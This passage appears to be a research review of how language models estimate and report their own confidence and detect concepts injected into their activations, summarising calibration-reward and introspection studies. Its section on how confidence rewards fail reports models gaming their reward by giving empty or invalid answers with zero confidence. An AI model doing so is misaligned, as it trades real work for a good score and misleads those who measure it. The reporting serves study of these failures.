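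Alongside this improvement, the trained 3B model withheld many answers that it would otherwise have got right. Allowing it to abstain lowered its accuracy from 51.2 to 40.9 per cent, but lowered the untrained model's by only 0.3 points.

To try to rule out familiarity with the subject as an explanation, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, which raised its accuracy on them from 1.5 to 51.6 per cent, then ran the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Type-2 $d'$ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. However, the model's replies matched its results at most 54 per cent of the time, whereas a $d'$ of 0.65 would imply about 63 per cent if the replies were evenly divided between "yes" and "no". Both figures can be right only if the model gave the same reply to at least about nine in ten questions, so the $d'$ depends on a small number of exceptions.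 This is weak evidence that the model could tell which of the new facts it had learned.

Park and colleagues then applied only some of the weight changes from training to the same model. The largest 10 per cent of the changes gave about three quarters of the gain. Park and colleagues suggest that a specialised subnetwork might be responsible, but an evolution strategy also leaves random noise in every weight, so dropping the smallest changes may mostly remove noise. The subnetwork would also contain about 150 million weights, a tenth of the model.

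### Using confidence without stating it

A model's decisions can depend on its confidence even when nobody has trained it to make those decisions. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman tested this with games modelled on experiments in which an animal can decline a trial when it is unsure. In his original Delegate Game, the prompt shows the model 50 earlier questions with its own answers, not marked right or wrong, and whether a simulated teammate got each question right. For each new question, the model can answer or hand over to the teammate, without having to rate its confidence. The aim is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

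A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured how strongly a model's decision to answer correlated with whether it had been right in an earlier test, after controlling for topic, question length, human ratings of difficulty and other cues. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, this partial correlation was at most 0.3. When he replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, it reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. The entropy figures are higher partly because a model can only act on the signal it has, and the answer probabilities predicted correctness only poorly to moderately, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75.

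Ackerman also asked the models to rate their confidence. In most cases, the models' delegation decisions followed the entropy more closely than their ratings did, and the ratings depended more on surface cues.

A simpler explanation than self-monitoring is that the possible output tokens compete for probability. If a model is certain that the answer is B, it puts most of its probability on "B", which leaves little for the token that means "delegate". The model then answers without assessing itself. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model chose only whether to answer or delegate and saw the question again later. The relationship with entropy became weaker but generally remained in the models he tested, so competition between tokens may explain part of the result, but not all of it.

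The models used their confidence badly. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, and some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Ackerman suspects that post-training gave some models habits that override the confidence signal. Post-training may also have improved the signal itself.

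His Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats an earlier question, says that the model's previous answer was wrong without showing it, and asks for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. As a baseline, another prompt says only that the answer was lost in transmission. Many newer models changed their answers more often than under this baseline, but the increase was at most half what it should have been. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both sets of questions couldn't be explained by random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise. Models that did well at delegating didn't reliably do well at this game, so the two are probably separate skills.

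### A controller outside the model

If models have useful confidence but act on it poorly, software can act on it for them. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before and after each problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when they were less confident.

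The researchers then built a controller around Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing its weights:

1. The model rates its chance of solving the problem, before doing any work on it.
2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer, with a short reason.
3. A small classifier reads both ratings and decides whether to stop or try again. Cao and colleagues fitted it to 100 separate problems with marked answers.
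4. A new attempt sees the earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not the earlier working, which might lead it into the same mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a final step picks one by comparing their reasoning. It doesn't see the ratings.

On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3 to 56.9 per cent, with an average of 2.4 attempts. It rose from 16 to 42 per cent on problems where the model rated its first answer low-confidence, but fell slightly, from 67 to 64 per cent, where it rated that answer high-confidence.

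Much of the gain doesn't depend on confidence ratings. Making four attempts at every problem and letting a model combine them, without the ratings, gave 53.7 per cent, which accounts for more than five of the 8.6 points gained. This method cost $1.42 per problem, compared with $0.78 for the controller and $0.29 for a single attempt.

In a smaller test on 100 problems, a single attempt scored 44.0 per cent, the full procedure scored 47.0, and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts as the full procedure scored 45.7. The uncertainty on the full procedure's score is about ten points either way, so this test can't show that using the ratings improved accuracy. But the ratings were informative. When the controller used them to stop after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent when it stopped at random. Their clearest benefit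 is that they save attempts on problems the model has already solved.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models to pass all of the researchers' checks on discrimination and calibration, but usable confidence is more common than this result suggests. Gemini 3 Flash's rating before solving had an AUROC of 0.82 but failed on calibration, with an error of 0.47. The classifier that combined Gemini's two ratings reduced the error to 0.15 and had an AUROC of 0.83, higher than Claude's 0.76. A controller of this kind might therefore work for Gemini too, though Cao and colleagues ran their main experiments only on Claude. Gemma 4 is a harder case because its rating before solving had an AUROC of only 0.53.

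### What is left for training to do

These results mostly favour the view that training connects a signal the model already has to its reports and decisions. The signal can be measured before training, training on reports can improve decisions, training on decisions can improve reports, and a program outside the model can use the ratings without changing any weights. The ten-model experiment also fits this view on topics far from the training questions, where trained confidence mainly followed output consistency, but it fits less well on topics close to them.

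Even a controller outside the model needs some answers marked right or wrong. When Cao and colleagues replaced their fitted classifier with a hand-made rule, accuracy in the small test fell from 47.0 to 42.0 per cent, below that of a single attempt. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is good reason to expect one. A rating of 0.8 means different things in different models, and whether it justifies another attempt depends on the resources an attempt uses and the harm a mistake does. Someone has to supply that information, through a reward or a rule outside the model. A hundred marked problems may be enough for a rule, which takes far fewer resources than retraining a large model.

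The case for an outside rule also assumes that the signal is good enough and that it didn't come from training. Anthropic may have trained Claude Sonnet 4.6 to report its confidence well, in which case the controller still depends on a training objective. And a rule can't help where the ratings contain too little information. Claude's ratings of its answers had a standard deviation of 0.27 across different problems, but the median standard deviation across attempts at the same problem was only 0.048. In the small test, picking the highest-rated of four attempts gave 44.0 per cent accuracy, the same as a single attempt. The model would need a better signal to choose between its own answers to one problem.

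## Reinforcement learning with and without a reward for confidence

Measuring the effect of a confidence reward directly requires training two copies of one model on the same questions, with a reward on stated confidence for only one. Damani and colleagues ran this test with the reward described earlier, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

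The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and ran the experiment on two sets of training questions. The first set was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. To vary how much of the needed information the model had, they removed both key paragraphs from a third of the questions and one key paragraph from another third. The second set was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can mark almost perfectly.

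The copy trained for correctness alone wrote its reasoning and an answer. The RLCR copy also wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its solution, and then a confidence from 0 to 1. To get a confidence from the correctness-only copy, the researchers added the start of a sentence about its confidence to the finished response and let the model fill in the number. These are the results after training on HotpotQA:

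| Test and measure | Base model | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Six other question sets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

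### What correctness-only training did to confidence

Correctness-only training made the model's confidence worse on HotpotQA, even though its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. After training, its calibration error of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.5 were exactly what a model would get by stating 100 per cent confidence on every question and answering 63 per cent correctly.

If the base model was overconfident throughout, its accuracy and calibration error imply an average confidence of about 93 per cent. In that case, training raised accuracy towards a confidence that was already too high, and raised the confidence slightly as well. On the six other sets, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error rose. Damani and colleagues' charts are consistent with this reading, since nearly all the copy's ratings on HotpotQA are between 0.9 and 1.

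A low calibration error can also hide the problem completely. On CommonsenseQA, one of the six other sets, every method was right about 90 per cent of the time, so a model that always gave a rating near 90 per cent looked well calibrated by coincidence.

The reward did not directly train the model to give high confidence ratings, since the model never stated a confidence during training. One possible cause is that training taught the model to write reasoning that commits firmly to an answer, and a high rating naturally follows such text.

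OLMo-2-7B-Instruct followed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-7B, with its AUROC on HotpotQA falling from 0.55 to 0.51. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, showed less damage. Its calibration error rose only from 0.34 to 0.36 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.29 on the other sets, and its AUROC on the other sets rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62. But it already answered 61 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly and gained less than two points, so this training may have changed it less.

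### What the Brier term added

Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On mathematics, both copies answered about 73 per cent of the problems correctly, but the copy trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.26 and 0.47 for the copy rewarded only for correctness.

Lowering every confidence rating to the average accuracy would have produced most of the improvement on HotpotQA. At an accuracy of 62.1 per cent, a constant confidence of 1 gives a Brier score of 0.38, and a constant confidence of 0.62 gives 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21, so telling the questions apart accounted for only the last 0.03. For OLMo-2, RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, no better than a constant rating would get, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

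The ratings still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-7B used the whole scale, with many ratings between 0.4 and 0.8. On the six other sets, the AUROC after RLCR was 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.65 for OLMo-2 and 0.71 for Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar questions, training therefore improved discrimination more reliably than calibration, and calibration errors of about 0.2 remained.

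The two copies differed in their output format as well as their reward, because only RLCR wrote an analysis before its rating. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested each copy both ways:

| Training and test | Calibration error without analysis | Calibration error with analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Correctness only, other sets | 0.46 | 0.39 |
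| RLCR, other sets | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The reward made a far larger difference than the analysis. The analysis also made RLCR's responses more than twice as long on HotpotQA and about two thirds longer on the other sets. It probably doesn't contain information that is missing from the solution. When the researchers trained separate classifiers to predict correctness, small ones did better with RLCR's analysis than with the correctness-only copy's solutions, but a classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either.

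RLCR also made the ratings more consistent. If a model gives one answer a confidence of 0.7 in one attempt and a contradictory answer 0.6 in the next, the ratings total more than 1, so at least one is too high. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on other questions, though less so than the correctness-only copy's. Weighting each of several sampled answers by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

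### Comparing the reward with other readouts

A developer could also train for correctness alone and estimate confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues tried this in several ways. The most expensive was a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a classifier to read a question and a solution and predict whether the solution was right. They also fitted a linear probe to the correctness-only copy's last layer, and calculated the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. The table gives the AUROC of each method:

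| Confidence estimate | HotpotQA | Mathematics | Other sets, after HotpotQA training | Other sets, after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated number | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Correctness only, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Correctness only, probe | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
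| RLCR, stated number | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, the probability the model gave its answer tokens, which was not trained as a confidence measure, separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's trained confidence ratings did. Its calibration error was 0.36, but it could be rescaled using answers already marked right or wrong. Training only for correctness had made the model's stated confidence useless but left a good signal in its token probabilities. On mathematics, those probabilities were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers. The model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final one, so the answer's tokens are probable whether or not the answer is right.

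The classifier beat RLCR on mathematics, 0.78 to 0.67, so RLCR's ratings did not reflect all the evidence in its solutions. RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its ratings as its answers improve, and its ratings can use the same internal representations as its answers. In the test without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on the other sets was 0.26, slightly above the classifier's 0.24, which supports the first explanation.

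A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR closed the gap on mathematics. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write analyses of 500 of the base model's solutions, and trained the model on these. Its AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 for ordinary RLCR. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction against this raised accuracy to 49.8 per cent.

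### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues left the answers alone and trained only the rating that follows them, using the logarithmic score. They compared the result with the untrained model, not with a copy trained for correctness. Their experiment therefore shows what a confidence reward adds to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but nothing about the effect of a correctness-only reward. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions:

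| Confidence estimate | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, before training | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Probe | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Stated number, after training | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Accuracy stayed at 63.1 per cent. The trained stated number's AUROC is 0.27 higher than the untrained stated number's, but only 0.04 higher than that of agreement among samples. Training mostly put information into the stated number that other readouts could already extract. This is useful in practice because a stated number takes a few tokens, while measuring agreement requires many complete answers.

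The method worked on four more models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.91 after training. Calibration was less consistent, with errors from 0.03 to 0.15. The probe had a lower calibration error on all four models.

The trained ratings transferred better to new subjects than the probe did. For medical examination questions, the ratings' AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and their calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, while the probe's AUROC was 0.55. For commonsense questions, the ratings' AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but their calibration error didn't improve. In the RLCR results, a trained rating also discriminated better than a classifier or probe on unfamiliar questions but wasn't reliably calibrated.

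Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested two versions of Leng and colleagues' changes to preference training. Both lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence, to 0.53 and 0.54, from 0.59 in the untrained model. Scoring confidence directly against the outcome worked much better than adjusting preferences.

### How confidence rewards fail

Damani and colleagues adapted confidence-only training to their own setting, with a much weaker result. They took the correctness-only copy, kept its reasoning and answers fixed, and applied the Brier penalty to the analysis and rating. The calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, and a constant rating equal to the average accuracy would get the same Brier score of 0.24. The model had apparently learned its average accuracy but hardly anything about which of its answers were right.

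Two differences from the trivia experiment may explain this. First, there was less information to find, since a probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on Llama's trivia answers but only 0.55 on the correctness-only copy's HotpotQA answers. Second, reinforcement learning can only reward ratings that the model sometimes produces, and this copy nearly always produced ratings close to 1. Damani and colleagues likewise suspect that correctness-only training leaves too little variety for later training to work with.

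A worse failure occurred when the Brier penalty was the only reward and covered the whole response. The model maximised its reward by giving empty or trivial answers and stating a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell from 63 per cent to zero, while its calibration error and Brier score were both zero, the best possible score.

The logarithmic score had mixed results when combined with a reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game in which the model saw up to five earlier draws from five options of unknown probability and predicted the next one. With the Brier penalty, the model guessed correctly 34.4 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every turn.

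On HotpotQA, the same logarithmic reward caused no collapse. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent and the calibration error was 0.07, both only slightly worse than with the Brier penalty. In theory, failing deliberately earns more reward on average whenever an honest attempt has less than about a 65 per cent chance of success, which must be true of many HotpotQA questions. But the model would have had to discover this strategy for itself on HotpotQA, whereas the prompt for the guessing game said that it could give the invalid answer with zero confidence.

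Rewarding abstention trains a model without requiring it to state its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues trained a copy that earned 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for saying it didn't know and nothing for a wrong answer. When they later told it to answer every question and rate its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31 and the AUROC was 0.61. Such a reward trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50 per cent, but gives it no incentive to distinguish 60 per cent from 95.

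### Rewarding agreement with the model's own uncertainty

All the rewards so far compare confidence with the truth. Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, the method of Liu and colleagues, mainly compares it with the model's own uncertainty. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 responses and states a confidence after every sentence.
2. A larger model checks whether other sampled responses support each sentence. The level of support serves as an estimate of the model's internal confidence in that sentence.
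3. The actual faithfulness of a response is the share of its sentences where the stated and internal confidence differ by less than 0.1.
4. A separate prompt shows the model its response and asks how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that its ratings match its internal confidence. The reply is its predicted faithfulness.
5. Training reinforces responses that earn more than the group average. If a response is also more faithful than average, an accurate prediction makes the reinforcement stronger.

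The accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2.$$

Suppose a response has four sentences:

| Sentence | Stated confidence | Support from other samples | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | No |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Yes |

Its actual faithfulness is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.95, then $Z = 1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. If it predicts 0.25, then $Z = 1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$.

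The method multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$. If this response earned 0.2 more for faithfulness than the group average, the good prediction would raise that to 0.39 and the poor one to 0.35. A response with below-average faithfulness keeps its ordinary negative signal, whatever the model predicted. The rewards for correctness, ordinary calibration and format also stay the same.

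In this example, the quality of the prediction matters much less than the boost that both responses get. Even a poor prediction increases the weight on faithfulness by three quarters. A comparison with and without $Z$ therefore tests both a bonus for self-knowledge and a greater weight on faithfulness. Comparing against a run with a fixed multiplier close to 2 would isolate the bonus.

The bonus may not require self-knowledge either. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, training reinforces the response and its ratings, while the prediction comes from a separate prompt. If a model predicted 0.95 every time, $Z$ would still be highest for the most faithful responses, so it would act as a further reward for faithfulness. The researchers report that the model's predictions became more accurate during training, but that could also happen with a constant high prediction, because actual faithfulness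 rises toward it.

### What the 63 per cent measures

Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness on ten sets of questions, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives weight to every level of internal confidence. They ran the reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions from only one of the ten, a trivia set called PopQA. These are the average scores:

| | Llama3.1-8B faithfulness | Llama3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B faithfulness | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
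|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Trained without $Z$ | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Trained with $Z$ | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The paper claims a gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning. This is a relative gain in average faithfulness, not in accuracy or ordinary calibration. It matches the result for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.83 compared with 0.51 for the standard version. For Llama3.1-8B, the gain is 9 per cent. The "standard" version has the same faithfulness reward and lacks only the scaling by $Z$, so it is not a correctness-only control.

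The large figure is mostly due to the standard version failing to generalise. On PopQA itself, Qwen3-8B scored 0.75 without $Z$ and 0.85 with it, a gain of 13 per cent. On a test of whether a response contains a hallucination, it scored 0.20 without $Z$ and 0.82 with it. The model had scored 0.54 on that test before training, so training without $Z$ made it less faithful there.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on examples from all ten sets, with the internal confidence of each sentence as the target. The models had therefore already been trained on faithful ratings for every kind of question in the test, which makes the transfer to the other nine sets less surprising. Both versions were fine-tuned this way, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

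High scores on this measure can also overstate how well a model monitors itself. In the older version of the score, which averages evenly over all levels of internal confidence, a model that always stated 0.5 would get 0.75, because its average distance from the internal confidence would be 0.25. Liu and colleagues use a refined version, which may give a different figure. Their charts suggest that the trained models weren't relying on always stating a middling confidence, since faithfulness was about as good at very low and very high internal confidence as in the middle.

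The choice of training questions had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers asked each model to rate how well its wording matched its internal confidence on a pool of questions, then trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen questions instead, faithfulness still rose to 0.76, but accuracy fell from 55 to 23 per cent. High faithfulness does not prevent this, since a model can report its uncertainty perfectly even when most of its answers are wrong.

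### When truth and internal uncertainty disagree

The two targets can conflict. Suppose a model is asked a group of questions about popular misconceptions several times. It gives the same answer to each question every time, but is right on only 30 per cent of them. Its internal confidence, measured by agreement among its repeated answers, is 1.

| Stated confidence | Average RLCR reward | Distance from internal confidence |
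|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0 |

The best rating is 0.3 under RLCR and 1 under a pure faithfulness reward. Under the full metacognitive reward, it would depend on the weights of the reward's other terms.

RLCR can produce the rating of 0.3 only if the model can recognise these questions as a group. If it can't distinguish them from other questions that it answers consistently, and it is right on 80 per cent of all such questions, the best rating it can give is 0.8. Ratings trained with the two rewards would then rank the model's answers in much the same order and differ mainly in scale. The experiment with ten models suggests that this is common on unfamiliar topics, where even confidence trained on accuracy mostly followed output consistency.

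A faithful rating is also only as good a guide to the truth as the internal confidence it reflects. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of that confidence separately, using a Brier score that compares agreement among samples with accuracy. For Llama3.1-8B, the score improved from 0.33 to 0.20 in training without $Z$, but only to 0.26 with $Z$. Training with $Z$ therefore produced ratings that matched the model's internal confidence more closely, but that confidence was a poorer guide to whether the model was right. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier score was better with $Z$ (0.19) than without it (0.26).

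## Detecting a concept planted in the model's activations

Researchers can only estimate a model's internal uncertainty, but they can put a known state into the model and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by adding a vector representing a concept to the activations of Claude models, a form of steering he calls concept injection. The model reads the same text with or without the vector, so if it reports a detection only when the vector is present, the report must depend on its internal state.

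### What counts as introspection

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}.$$

He then injected this vector while the model answered a different prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

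A model that answers "bread" hasn't necessarily introspected. The vector makes the word more probable in almost any reply, so the model could produce it without having any information about its own state. Lindsey therefore sets four criteria for an introspective report:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report depends causally on the state it describes. A model that has learned to call itself a neural network is accurate, but it would give the same answer whatever its state.
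- **Internality:** the state affects the report inside the model, and not through text the model has already written and can read back.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it, so the report isn't just an urge to say "bread" turned into words.

Injecting a concept tests grounding directly, because the researcher controls the model's internal state. To test internality, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed a detection before it mentioned the concept. His evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect. A vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so a model that correctly answers "yes" must have done some further processing of the injected state.

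With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections often went unreported, while with very strong ones the concept dominated the reply. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

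Lindsey also checked whether injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and it didn't say "yes" any more often than it did without injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injected thoughts to the model. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

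The base models that Lindsey tested often produced false positives when no concept had been injected, and none performed above chance. Post-training therefore seemed to matter, but Claude's training is not public, so outsiders can't tell from these results which stage was responsible.

### Which training stage made the difference

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which this ability appears in open models. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported a detection in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and about 40 per cent of trials with one, so its reports were no guide to whether a concept had been injected. The instruction-tuned version gave no false positives and detected a moderate share of the injections.

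OLMo-3.1-32B allows a finer comparison because its developers published the model after each stage of training. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning made many false claims. The version after DPO was the first to make almost none while still detecting some injections.

Macar and colleagues then ran the training themselves. Most of their runs started from the supervised version of OLMo and used LoRA on 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model claimed to detect a concept when one was injected minus how often it did so when none was, and how often it both detected and named the injected concept.

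| Training | Detections minus false claims (percentage points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the usual reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO applied straight to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO, pairs shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Supervised training on rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
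| DPO, pairs reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Supervised training on preferred responses makes no use of the rejected ones. DPO contrasts the two, and Macar and colleagues conclude that this contrast is the main cause of the improvement. It can't be the whole explanation, because training on reversed pairs has the same contrast and gave the worst result. The model must also learn something from what makes the preferred responses better. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on the subject, since preference pairs from any single subject area gave a positive result, from +3.8 to +14.9 points. The ability is therefore unlikely to have come from a few training examples about the nature of AI.

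A model would score zero if the injection had no effect on its answers. The models with supervised training scored below zero because they claimed fewer detections with an injection than without one, so the injection did affect their answers. They may have claimed fewer because the injection disrupted replies that would otherwise have begun with a false claim.

DPO produced reports that distinguished injected trials from ordinary ones, even though it did not reward reports about activations. This is the clearest example so far of a by-product signal, because the researchers could add and remove the training that caused it. But the effect is modest. Standard DPO raised the rate of detecting and naming the concept to 7.0 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent after supervised training on the same preferred answers.

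### What pretraining supplies

Base models are much better at identifying where an injection occurred than whether there was one. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them by setting random values to zero or adding random noise. All eight models identified the disturbed sentence with around 80 per cent accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough. The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B was already above chance, and every later version was above 95 per cent.

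Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found a stronger result in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. When they injected a vector at one of nine sentences, the base version of OLMo 3 32B identified the sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. Accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when they injected a vector of the same strength a few layers later, so a poor score in one setting doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

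The model's activations showed which sentence had been altered long before the model could report it. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model's answers were at chance, but a linear probe on its activations found the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time. A probe reached 37.2 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a strong disturbance leaves traces in the activations of later tokens even without training.

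A model can identify which sentence received an injection by choosing the one that looks most disturbed. To tell whether there was an injection at all, it must also compare the disturbance with a standard for what is normal. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, DPO made OLMo less likely to answer "yes" when it was uncertain, without reducing its sensitivity to the disturbances.

Greater caution doesn't fully explain the results of Macar and colleagues. A model that only became more cautious would claim fewer detections both with and without an injection. It would not normally switch from claiming detections less often with an injection than without one to claiming them more often. The best reading of the three studies is that an injection leaves traces in the model even without DPO, and DPO connects those traces to a useful yes-or-no answer.

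### How the detection works

Macar and colleagues traced detection in the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can measure and change separately. Gate features, in the later layers, push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, respond to different kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. The model therefore answers "no" by default, but an injection can change the answer if it activates enough evidence carriers.

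To test this account, the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal values during injected trials. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model produced false reports of detection in up to 25.1 per cent of them. The gates therefore cause much of the effect, but other parts of the model also contribute.

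Naming the concept depends largely on parts of the model other than the gates. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a concept and let the model finish, resetting the gates lowered the rate of correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors in each direction. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model claimed a detection both times. A simple push towards "yes" can't explain this, because reversing the vector should then push the model towards "no".

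The main gate responds to injections much more weakly in the base model, which fits the finding that post-training makes the model's answers reliable. But post-training also seems to hide part of the model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed an activation direction that causes the model to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false claims of an injection rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore lead it to deny injections that have left a clear trace.

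Two other studies found information that didn't reach the model's answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model weakened in the final layers. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection was possible raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, and false claims by only 0.6 percentage points. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every scorable trial when asked whether anything had changed. Its stated confidence still separated altered trials from unaltered ones, with an AUROC of 0.65, so a yes-or-no question can miss a signal that affects other parts of the reply.

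### What direct training adds

Macar and colleagues also trained Gemma3-27B to detect injections, but they trained only a single bias vector, which adds the same numbers to the activations at one layer on every input. The training set had 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injected and ordinary trials. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, and the model still made no false claims.

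Because the bias vector is the same in every trial, it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected. That information must come from the rest of the model, so this is strong evidence that training brought out an existing signal. The test of transfer was fairly narrow, though, since the researchers made the new vectors the same way and asked the same question.

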